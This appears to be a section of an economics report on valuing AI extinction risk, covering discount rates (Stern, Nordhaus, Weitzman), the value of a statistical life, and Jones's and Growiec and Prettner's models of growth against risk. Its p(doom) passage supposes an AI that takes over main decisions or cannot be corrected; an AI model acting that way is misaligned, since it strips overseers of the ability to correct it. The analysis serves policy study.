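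Borrowing to spend today avoids the problem of timing, because the borrower benefits even if nobody else ever notices the danger. But the gain is small. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to pay about one percentage point more in interest than someone who expects none. Banks usually charge households at least that much more than the government pays. Most people who are right about the risk therefore cannot profit from it, and their borrowing will not push interest rates to the correct level.

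The lithium traders also had something to discover, since some people knew what was in the bomb. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the risk from AI. A price can combine many investors' guesses, but it reflects little information beyond what those investors have.

How much a calm market should reassure us depends on the size of the risk. With real rates near 3%, investors clearly do not expect a 70% chance of extinction within three years, since that would add about 50 percentage points to rates. They could easily believe in a 5% chance by 2100, which would add less than the amount yields fell in a single day in October. A 10% chance within ten years should be large enough to notice, but rates have risen by more than that since 2022 and nobody can say with confidence why. The market is better evidence against imminent explosive economic growth. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin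 on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin said that the thirty-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still far below what it would be if investors shared Silicon Valley's expectations.

In the worked case, the whole 5% risk falls on the day of release. If investors knew the date and agreed with the estimate, the real interest rate on one-year loans would rise by more than five percentage points and the ten-year rate by half a point. If the lab decided to wait a year, the one-year rate would return to normal, because borrowers would repay those loans before the release, but the two-year rate would still be about two points higher. Investors would have to learn of the danger from the lab or its regulators, however, so a government that used interest rates to measure it would mostly be getting information it already had.

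## Choosing a social discount rate: Stern, Nordhaus and AI

A government considering whether to restrain an AI lab has to decide how much weight to give the welfare of people a century from now against the cost of a policy today, and bond yields alone are not enough to set that weight. Chow and his co-authors used the Ramsey rule to explain market interest rates, but economists more often use it to recommend a discount rate to governments. Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus both applied it to climate change in the mid-2000s. Stern arrived at 1.4% and Nordhaus at about 5.5%, so Stern favored faster cuts in emissions, though only some of their arguments also apply to AI.

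### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a government can take money from people today and use it to give people $1 in t years. The Ramsey rule gives the largest sum it should take. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and economists usually assume that its value falls with consumption, c, in a simple way:

u′(c) = c^(−η)

Here u′(c) is the welfare that one more dollar brings, and η is the curvature of utility (written as 1/σ in the equation for interest rates). If η is 1, someone who is twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar. If η is 2, they get a quarter as much. When consumption grows at a rate g, a dollar in t years therefore brings e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as a dollar now. Pure time preference, ρ, reduces the weight of that welfare by a further factor of e^(−ρt). The most the government should take today is the product of the two:

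e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

This is the present value of $1 at a discount rate of

r = ρ + ηg

The first term depends on when people live, and the second depends on how rich they are. A government with no pure time preference would still discount money at 2% if consumption grew by 2% a year and η were 1. If it expected people to become poorer, its discount rate could be negative.

Growth is a forecast, but the other two inputs are partly moral judgements. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014), in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, interpret η as the largest sacrifice one generation should make for another. If one group is twice as rich as another, it should give up to $2 to transfer $1 when η is 1, and up to $4 when η is 2. Government policies imply different values of η. British income taxes since the Second World War imply an average of 1.6,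 while the amounts rich countries give in foreign aid imply 0.7.

### Two rates and two carbon prices

Stern wrote his review of the economics of climate change for the British government, which published it in 2006. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, had been building models of the same problem since the early 1990s. The table gives Stern's inputs and those of Nordhaus's 2007 model.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
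|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Curvature of utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption (g) | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate (ρ + ηg) | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Present value of $100 of damage in 100 years | $24.90 | $0.47 |

According to Arrow and colleagues, Nordhaus's discount rate falls from 6.5% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2095 as growth slows, so 5.5% is a midpoint.

Stern concluded that the world should cut emissions sharply and immediately. He put the harm from each ton of carbon at $311, or about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) agreed that carbon should cost more but calculated a price of only $17 per ton of carbon for 2005, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100. The optimal policy in his model cut emissions by 6% at first and by 25% at the end of the century.

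To find out how much of the difference came from discounting, Nordhaus took a version of his model with a curvature of 1, like Stern's, and replaced its pure time preference, which started at 3%, with Stern's 0.1%. This change alone raised the carbon price for 2005 ninefold, from $17 to $159, and the recommended cut for 2015 became 50%. Stern's price was still about twice as high, and Nordhaus could not say why, because the two used different models.

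According to the Cato Institute, the US government estimated the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden, largely because the two administrations used different discount rates.

### Does a date of birth matter?

Stern's best argument is that the date of someone's birth has no moral importance. At a pure time preference of 1.5%, a person's suffering a century from now counts for less than a quarter of the same suffering today, and it is hard to name anything about that person that would justify this. Frank Ramsey, for whom the rule is named, thought such discounting ethically indefensible in 1928. The 2014 article has 13 authors, and many of them agree with Ramsey, although Nordhaus is one of the 13. The one possible exception they make is discounting for the chance that future generations will never exist.

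The argument supports a low ρ but does not bear on η, so it cannot by itself produce a rate of 1.4%. A government can also show equal concern for every generation without adding up everyone's welfare as Stern does. Nordhaus points out that it could require each generation to leave at least as much capital as it inherited, or try to help the poorest generation as much as possible. The poorest generation is probably the present one, so under the second rule people today would consume more and save less.

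Arrow and colleagues add that a zero rate reflects personal ethical beliefs, which the rest of society may not share. This is a fair objection to an adviser who presents 0.1% as an economic finding, but a weaker one to the principle, because most people who discount the future have never considered whether their great-grandchildren's pain matters less than their own.

### What else the money could earn

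Nordhaus's best argument is that climate policy should be compared with other investments. Suppose a climate policy returns 1.4% a year while ordinary investments return 5.5%. A dollar spent on the policy gives people living a century from now $4, while a dollar invested elsewhere gives them $211. A government that cares about those people should choose the ordinary investment, even if it values their welfare as highly as its own voters'. The argument assumes that somebody makes the investment and that nobody spends the proceeds in the meantime.

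Nordhaus also objects that Stern's inputs do not match how people save. If governments applied them to the whole economy, Nordhaus's model implies that saving would almost double and the world would have to consume about 14% less, or $6 trillion a year. The people who benefited would be much richer than those who consumed less. At Stern's growth rate, average consumption rises from $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage.

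A very low discount rate also makes present decisions depend on remote possibilities. Nordhaus imagines a flaw in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's method would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. If the flaw had only a 10% chance of existing, the method would still justify $1 trillion, and almost as much if the damage began in 2400. At conventional rates, the payment in the 10% case would be 0.0002% of income. He warns that governments with near-zero discount rates might start wars over "speculative futuristic technologies three centuries ahead".

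Observed returns are hard to rely on because there are many to choose from. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites average returns since 1900, after inflation, of 0.8% a year on short-term government debt and 1.8% on government bonds, while Nordhaus assumes 5% on capital in one of his examples. Individuals seem far less patient than any of these figures suggest. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future at an average of 33% a year. Some of the 13 authors object to all such evidence, because people who save for their own retirement are not choosing between themselves and the unborn.

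In climate economics, however, one can accept Stern's moral case for a near-zero pure time preference and still recommend Nordhaus's policy. If capital returns 5% and consumption grows by 2%, the Ramsey rule requires that ρ + 2η = 5. A curvature (η) of 1 then implies a pure time preference (ρ) of 3%, and a pure time preference of zero implies a curvature of 2.5. Nordhaus reran his model with Stern's 0.1% and a curvature of 2.25, a combination that matched the economic data, and got a 2005 carbon price of $19.55, close to his original $17. The published abstract of *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2007) accordingly attributes Stern's conclusions to a near-zero rate "combined with a specific utility function".

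The argument about alternative investments fails when the harm is extinction. People in a hotter world could use the $211 to build sea walls or move, but after extinction nobody would be left to receive it. Investments can compensate survivors of a partial catastrophe, and their returns still matter when a government chooses between spending on safety now and spending more later. But if the danger may arrive within a few years, the money may have little time to grow.

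### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

Martin Weitzman, whose work on fat tails also influenced the climate debate, did not fully agree with either side. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists were "a lot less sure" of the right one than they supposed. His earlier *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) shows that when the right rate is uncertain, we should average the present values that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves.

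Suppose the long-run return on capital will turn out to be either 1.4% or 5.5%, with equal probability.

| $100 due in | Value at 1.4% | Value at 5.5% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $87.02 | $58.54 | $72.78 | 3.2% |
| 100 years | $24.90 | $0.47 | $12.69 | 2.1% |
| 300 years | $1.54 | $0.00001 | $0.77 | 1.6% |

The average of the two rates is 3.45%, at which $100 due in a century is worth $3.36 today. The correct value is the average of the present values at each rate, which is nearly four times as high. At the higher rate, money in the distant future is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of this average comes from the possibility that the rate is low. As the horizon lengthens, the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest rate that anyone considers possible.

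The French and British governments already use declining rates, but the argument for them has met several objections. One is that averaging the possible future values of a dollar invested today, instead of the possible present values of a future dollar, gives a rate that rises over time. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, show that this contradiction disappears once people adjust their consumption to the rates they face, and that the long-run rate declines.

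Another objection concerns how quickly the discount rate declines. It falls only if low rates tend to persist. If rates varied independently from year to year, high and low years would tend to cancel out. Arrow and colleagues describe two models based on two centuries of American bond yields. In the model where changes in yields are permanent, the rate falls from 4% to 2% in 100 years. In the one where yields gradually return to an average, the same fall takes 300 years.

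Weitzman also asked more than 2,000 economists which rate to use for climate policy and treated the spread of their answers as uncertainty about the true rate. The resulting schedule starts at 4% for the first five years and drops in steps to 1% after 75 years and zero after 300. Arrow and colleagues object that economists may disagree because they have different moral views, in which case there is no true rate to discover. Stern and Nordhaus likewise differ not only in their growth forecasts but also over whether people's welfare should count for less because they are born later, and more research on interest rates would not settle that moral question.

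A discount rate that reaches zero also makes the present value of the loss from extinction infinite, because the loss continues forever. Any reduction in the risk, however small, would then justify any cost. The calculation needs a rate that stays above zero to give a usable answer.

*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) simulates many possible futures, each with its own rate of economic growth and therefore its own discount rate. This method suits AI well because growth forecasts vary far more for AI than for climate change.

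### What specialists recommend

Stern's and Nordhaus's rates lie towards the edges of professional opinion. In 2014 Drupp and colleagues asked 627 economists who had published on discounting which rate a government should use for a global project with effects more than 100 years away, and about 180 answered. Their answers ranged from zero to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.3%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

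Few of the experts simply applied the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues inserted each expert's inputs into it, the average result was 3.5%, more than a percentage point above what the experts recommended. The experts' comments suggest some reasons. Those who mentioned uncertainty chose rates about 0.7 points lower than the others, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of nature chose rates about one point lower. Experts who considered only justice between generations typically chose rates two points below those who considered only market returns, although 80% of the experts thought a government should consider both.

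This agreement on 2% is less useful for valuing extinction risk because the question was about money. The experts agreed less on pure time preference, which matters more when survival is at stake. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and one expert chose 8%.

### Extinction inside the discount rate

Stern's only reason for pure time preference was that humanity might die out, from causes such as an asteroid. He put the chance at 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. Nordhaus called the 0.1% figure "only vaguely justified", and for AI it may be much too low. A 10% risk of extinction from AI within ten years, or about 1.05% a year, would be roughly ten times Stern's allowance. Adding it would raise Stern's discount rate from 1.4% to 2.45% and Nordhaus's from 5.5% to about 6.55%.

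For most public projects, this adjustment is correct. If a city builds a flood barrier that will start protecting people in ten years, and there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive by then, the expected benefit is 10% smaller.

Growiec and Prettner show why extinction affects the discount rate of a society differently from ordinary death. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying and M the yearly chance of human extinction. Selfish people care about both equally, since either would end their own consumption. They multiply the value of each later year by

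(1 − M)(1 − m)

People who care about their descendants as much as themselves worry less about m, the risk of individual death, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. Having children cannot offset M, the risk that everyone dies at once. If births exactly replace deaths, the discount factor for a family or a whole society is therefore 1 − M. With m at 1% and M at 1.05%, a selfish person would discount at about 2% a year and the society at 1.05%.

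Growiec and Prettner conclude that the prospect of extinction, paradoxically, discourages investment in measures that might prevent it, because it discourages saving, as Chow and his co-authors argued. The one exception they allow is a measure that people believe will reduce the risk. In that case, people can approve the measure and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

A year of AI safety work is worth considering only because it might make extinction less likely. If a government included the original extinction hazard in the rate it used to discount the benefits of that work, it would treat the deaths it could prevent as a reason not to prevent them. For example, if a policy permanently removes a hazard of 1.05% a year, the discount rate for its benefits should exclude that 1.05%.

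| | In 10 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity is alive without the policy | 90% | 35% |
| Chance with the policy | 100% | 100% |
| True gain from the policy | 10 points | 65 points |
| Gain if the old hazard is also used as a discount rate | 9 points | 23 points |

The mistake is small over a decade but understates the benefit by almost two-thirds after a century. The remedy is to leave the hazard out of the discount rate and compare survival curves with and without the policy. In the first section's expression for a society's welfare, the policy then changes S_t but not ρ. Stern's wording is consistent with this, because he called pure time preference "relevant only to account for the exogenous possibility of extinction", where "exogenous" means that the policy cannot affect it.

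The calculation should still include dangers that the policy does not reduce, and on this point the paradox is partly right. Saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. If nothing else limits the future, a constant hazard of 1.05% a year gives humanity an expected future of about 95 years, and cutting the hazard by 0.1 percentage points adds only about ten years. The same cut from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500 years. But halving the total hazard doubles the expected future, however large the hazard was.

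In the worked case, all the danger falls on a single day, so a flood barrier that opens after the release loses 5% of its expected value once, whether it opens a year or a century later. A constant yearly rate would discount the distant benefits far too much.

A constant hazard is also a strong assumption over long periods. At Stern's 0.1% a year, humanity has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. If we allow a one in ten chance that the true hazard is only 0.001% a year, the chance of surviving that long rises to 9%. Over such long periods, nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the lowest possible hazard, much as the lowest discount rate dominates in Weitzman's calculation.

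Unlike extinction risk, the risk of a catastrophe with survivors lowers the discount rate. After an economic collapse, people are poorer and an extra dollar is worth more to them, so a government should put more aside for that possibility. Arrow and colleagues cite an estimate that this risk lowers the rate by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points if η is 2. Surveys that combine extinction and other disasters in one probability therefore do not show whether to raise or lower the discount rate.

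### Fast growth and the value of survival

AI may also change the growth term. If it raised consumption growth to 10% a year and η were 2, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate above 20%, even with Stern's rate of pure time preference.

No government can be sure of such a boom. Suppose it is as likely as continued growth of 1.3%. If we discount each future at its own rate and average the results, as the climate modellers do, the equivalent rate is about 8% over ten years but only 3.4% over a century. The slow-growth future accounts for almost all of the present value of distant benefits, because people would need the money more if growth were slow.

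It would be a mistake to discount survival at 20% in the same way. Rapid growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to people, but it does not make their lives less worth living. To see this in the algebra, let u(c_t) be the welfare in a year of life at time t. In dollars of that time, the year is worth u(c_t)/u′(c_t). Discounting this at ρ + ηg gives

e^(−(ρ + ηg)t) × u(c_t)/u′(c_t) = e^(−ρt) × u(c_t)/u′(c_0)

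The growth term drops out because people would pay more dollars for another year of life as they get richer, which cancels the extra discounting and leaves only pure time preference, ρ. A government can discount welfare directly at ρ, or it can use the full rate of more than 20% if it also raises the dollar value of life over time. If it uses the full rate but keeps today's dollar value of life, it greatly undervalues the survival of future people.

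Environmental economists make a similar correction for nature. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) argue that goods without a market price become more valuable as other goods become more plentiful, which makes future climate damage more costly. Survival is an extreme case because people need it to enjoy anything else.

This also means that Nordhaus's two calibrations are no longer equivalent when applied to extinction. His model gave nearly the same carbon price with a pure time preference that started at 3% and a curvature of 1 as it did with 0.1% and 2.25. But if welfare stays constant, the whole human future is worth only a little more than 33 years of today's welfare under the first calibration, compared with 1,000 years under the second. Someone who accepts Stern's moral principle must therefore place a very high value on survival, even if they reject his carbon price.

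The same distinction applies to the benefits of AI. The Ramsey rule gives less weight to the extra income that AI brings to people who are already rich. But if AI also cures diseases, a government should discount the years of life gained at the same rate as the years that extinction would take away. Using ρ for one and 20% for the other would bias the comparison.

### Private and social rates by horizon

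Stern's and Nordhaus's rates exclude inflation, so the private rate must exclude it too for a fair comparison. If inflation is 2%, the 12% that shareholders require in the worked case becomes about 10%. The table gives the present value of $100 at each rate.

| $100 due in | Lab's owners (10%) | Nordhaus (5.5%) | Median expert (2%) | Stern (1.4%) | Stern's value divided by the owners' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
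| 1 year | $90.91 | $94.79 | $98.04 | $98.62 | 1.08 |
| 10 years | $38.55 | $58.54 | $82.03 | $87.02 | 2.3 |
| 20 years | $14.86 | $34.27 | $67.30 | $75.73 | 5.1 |
| 50 years | $0.85 | $6.88 | $37.15 | $49.90 | 59 |
| 100 years | $0.007 | $0.47 | $13.80 | $24.90 | 3,400 |

The present value of a benefit ten years away is 2.3 times higher at Stern's discount rate than at the owners', and for a benefit a hundred years away it is about 3,400 times higher. Nordhaus is roughly halfway between them in proportional terms, since his value for the hundred-year benefit is 65 times the owners' and Stern's is 53 times his. A government that adopted Nordhaus's rate would still give far more weight to the distant future than a company does.

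In the worked case, though, most of the consequences for people now alive come soon. Releasing now causes 400 million deaths on average, which is 5% of 8 billion. Waiting causes 320 million, a year later. If we discount deaths at Stern's rate of pure time preference, waiting is better by the equivalent of 80 million deaths today. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, the figure is 85 million, and at the owners' 10% it is 109 million. A higher rate makes waiting look better because it gives less weight to deaths that happen later.

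The result is similar if we count years of life. Suppose the average person would otherwise live another 40 years. Each person would then lose the equivalent of 39 years to extinction at Stern's pure time preference and 30 at Nordhaus's. Even at the owners' 10%, each would lose about 10. If the disaster came in 20 years instead of now, Stern would count the loss at 98% of its present value and Nordhaus at 74%. These differences are small compared with the disagreement over the probability of extinction.

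The Australian Treasury lecture gives further reason to think the dispute matters little for the present generation. It cites the economist Charles Jones, who values lives by what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of national income every year to reduce AI's existential risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In his main version that gives them no weight, the worthwhile share is above 8%.

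Counting later generations changes the valuation. The table assumes that every future year contains as much welfare as the present one, and that only the dangers already included in the discount rate could cut the future short. The whole future is then worth 1 divided by the yearly discount rate, measured in years of present welfare.

| Yearly mark-down of welfare | Value of the whole future, in years of today's welfare | Share that lies more than 100 years away |
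|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.5% (median expert) | 200 | 61% |
| 1.15% (Stern, plus a permanent AI hazard that the policy cannot reduce) | 87 | 32% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 67 | 22% |
| 10% (the lab's owners) | 10 | 0.005% |

In the third row, every decade after the release in question brings a new 10% risk from AI that nobody can reduce. Even Stern's principle then gives the future little more weight than Nordhaus's 1.5% does. If safety work now also made later systems safer, much more of the future would be at stake.

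A government that counts only people now alive can largely ignore the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus for a danger that may arrive within a decade or two. If it also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, Stern's rate of pure time preference makes the loss 15 times as large as Nordhaus's does.

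## Valuing the lives at stake

A government that wants to weigh people's survival against a year of lost economic gains has to express both in the same units, whichever discount rate it chooses. American agencies use dollars, and they base the conversion on how much money people pay to avoid small everyday risks or accept for taking them.

### What people pay for small risks

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Economists often estimate it from wages. Suppose a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar, safer job. Each year, ten thousand workers who take it receive $10 million extra between them, and on average one more of them dies. The VSL is therefore $10 million. It is hard to separate the extra pay for danger from the extra pay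 for skill, night shifts or unpleasant work. Economists also estimate the VSL from what people spend on safety equipment, or by asking them what they would pay to reduce their risk.

The economist Danial Lashkari gives the underlying algebra in his slides for a conference, Lashkari (2025), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. A worker with wage w and risk of death π has expected welfare (1 − π)u(w), if death counts as zero. For the worker to accept a slightly higher risk, the wage must rise enough to keep this product constant, so for small risks

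VSL = dw/dπ = u(w) / u′(w)

The numerator is what the worker would lose by dying, and the denominator converts it into dollars.

American agencies value a life at $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). For someone aged 40 with 40 years left, $10 million is $250,000 per year of life.

### One percentage point for the American public

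If the US government counts only its own 340 million residents, the percentage point of safety that a year's wait buys in the worked case is worth

0.01 × 340 million × $10 million = $34 trillion

Against this, the country loses a year of whatever the system would have added to the economy. Nobody knows how much that is, so we assume a generous 10% of GDP. One per cent of American GDP is a little over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), so the year's loss is about $3.1 trillion.

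| | Lab's owners (at 12%) | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cutting the risk by one percentage point | $10 billion | $34 trillion |
| Cost of a year's delay | $103 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| Net result of waiting | −$93 billion | +$31 trillion |

The public loses 30 times as much as the owners from the delay, but gains 3,400 times as much from the lower risk. This is because the government counts 340 million lives while the owners count only one company, and the discount rate contributes almost nothing to the difference.

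The 10% figure is based on the assumption that the system adds a fixed amount to output. If the system instead made the economy grow faster, a year's delay would leave people poorer in every later year, and the cost could be much larger.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. The version with the fullest tables is the working paper, Jones (2023). It starts with an AI that raises consumption by g a year and has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. If society runs it for T years, consumption grows by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Society should stop when

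v(c) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption and exposes lives worth v(c) to a risk of δ, so it is worthwhile if g exceeds δ · v(c). The discount rate cancels because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

Jones puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth about six years of consumption. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility.

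| Curvature | Value of a year of life, if consumption today is 1 | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, so people keep accepting the AI's risk until they are 55 times as rich. At a curvature of 2, welfare in a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would raise welfare by only a sixth, so it justifies little risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only five, and society should never switch the AI on at any of the three curvatures.

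Jones's second model is closer to the worked case, because the whole risk falls on the day of release. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk at which releasing the AI is better than never having it.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
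| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the limit as "2% or less" for a curvature of 2 or 3, which is stricter than the working paper's 4.9% at a curvature of 2. The 4.9% limit falls between the two risks in the worked case, 5% today and 4% in a year, so at a curvature of 2 society should refuse the system today and accept it in a year. At a curvature of 3, it should refuse both times.

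### If AI also lengthens lives

The last column shows how much the acceptable risk depends on medical progress. If AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, even a society with a curvature of 3 should accept a risk of about one in four.

Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, and one percentage point of that is the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which raises the value of a constant stream of welfare from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015 = 67 years. Society could therefore accept a 25% risk of extinction in exchange and be no worse off on average. Jones argues that it makes no difference whether a person dies of cancer or of AI, because only the total risk of death matters.

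His cutoffs compare releasing an AI with never releasing it, but the lab in the worked case can wait a year. We can add that choice to the same model. The table gives society's gain from waiting, in years of today's consumption per person.

| Curvature | Mortality unchanged | AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | +3.1 | +2.2 |

Only log utility combined with a medical revolution favours releasing now, and only by a small margin. Someone may think such benefits justify a 5% risk and still prefer to wait a year and take a 4% risk instead.

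A shorter pause with a smaller effect can fail the same test. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's first model. The pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9% and delays growth of 30% a year. It raises welfare only if the curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At a higher curvature, society runs the AI so briefly that a slightly lower yearly risk brings little benefit.

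The curvature also bears on who should decide how much risk to accept. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones observes that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poorer countries may also be more willing to take the risk, since an extra thousand dollars benefits them more.

### Nearly zero risk, or 16%?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result than Jones. They first break the probability of doom into steps:

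p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. The last term covers an AI that starts out well but cannot be corrected when circumstances change, which has probability p₄. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner have no evidence for any of the four and present their own values only as illustrations.

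They then ask what chance of immediate extinction a society should tolerate for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With future welfare discounted at 3% and a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the answer is 0.28%. At a curvature of 2, it is about 0.001%.

These limits are so low mainly because the model assigns life a far higher value than people's job choices imply. Welfare in the model is zero at subsistence, and the published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. The third column below gives the resulting value of a year of life. The last column repeats the calculation with Jones's value of six.

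| Curvature | Tolerable risk in the paper | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if that value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

With a value of life based on what people actually pay, the tolerable risk at the paper's preferred curvature is nearly 60 times as high. The conclusion that society should refuse such AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends on the assumed subsistence level.

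Their estimates of what society should pay for safety hold up better, because they use log utility, where the implied value of life is only about twice Jones's. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever. The economy in question grows by 30% a year, so after about seven years the remaining eighth would be as much as people consume today.

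### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in 2020 in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used a model to estimate that avoiding the pandemic's deaths was worth 28% of GDP.

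Lashkari finds the parallel thought-provoking but points out that Covid deaths were visible and the costs of preventing them well defined. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends around 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it.

In Jones's model, society spends a share s of GDP on safety every year for T years, after which the danger either strikes or passes. The risk falls from p₀ to

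p(s) = p₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · e^(−αs)], with α = −T · ln(1 − ξ)

φ is the fraction of the risk that any amount of spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that part that spending a year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, both are one half, p₀ is 1% and T is ten years, so spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, according to Jones |
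|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

No one knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, where the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raised the average to 18.4%. With no weight on future people but initial risks of up to 10%, the average was 20.7%.

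The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the equations, the fall in risk reflects ten years of spending, but the cost reflects only one. If we count the cost of all ten years, each of Jones's ten-year results applies to a risk ten times as high. Spending 15.8% is then right for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best amount is zero, or about 2.7% of GDP if one future generation counts. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are also too high.

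Jones's rougher estimate in the introduction does not have this problem. It values avoiding a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP per person a year for 20 years. This is the value of eliminating the risk, so it has to be reduced if spending removes only part of the risk. For someone who accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers, even the corrected model supports spending far more than governments now consider. The case depends on finding safety work that is more effective than Jones assumes if someone thinks the risk is 1%.

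The worked case makes such an assumption. In it, reducing the risk by one percentage point costs $3.1 trillion. Under Jones's baseline, with a starting risk of 5%, the same reduction would cost about $23 trillion, which is still less than $34 trillion.

Spending more and slowing down are also hard to separate. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans says a dramatic slowdown is the only known way to reduce it.

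### How far $10 million stretches

Workers who accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not sell their lives for $10 million, and few of them could pay that much to save themselves. The VSL applies to small risks, and scaling it up to large ones eventually gives sums that people don't have. To show where this scaling fails, the table uses Jones's utility function with a curvature of 2. It gives the share of all future consumption a person would give up to remove a risk of immediate death, if consumption would otherwise stay constant.

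| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |
| 100% | 600% | 86% |

The simple method is nearly right for a one-percentage-point change in risk, so $34 trillion is a reasonable estimate. It exceeds a year's GDP, but people would be paying out of a lifetime's income. It would be wrong to multiply it by 100 and value the survival of all Americans at $3,400 trillion.

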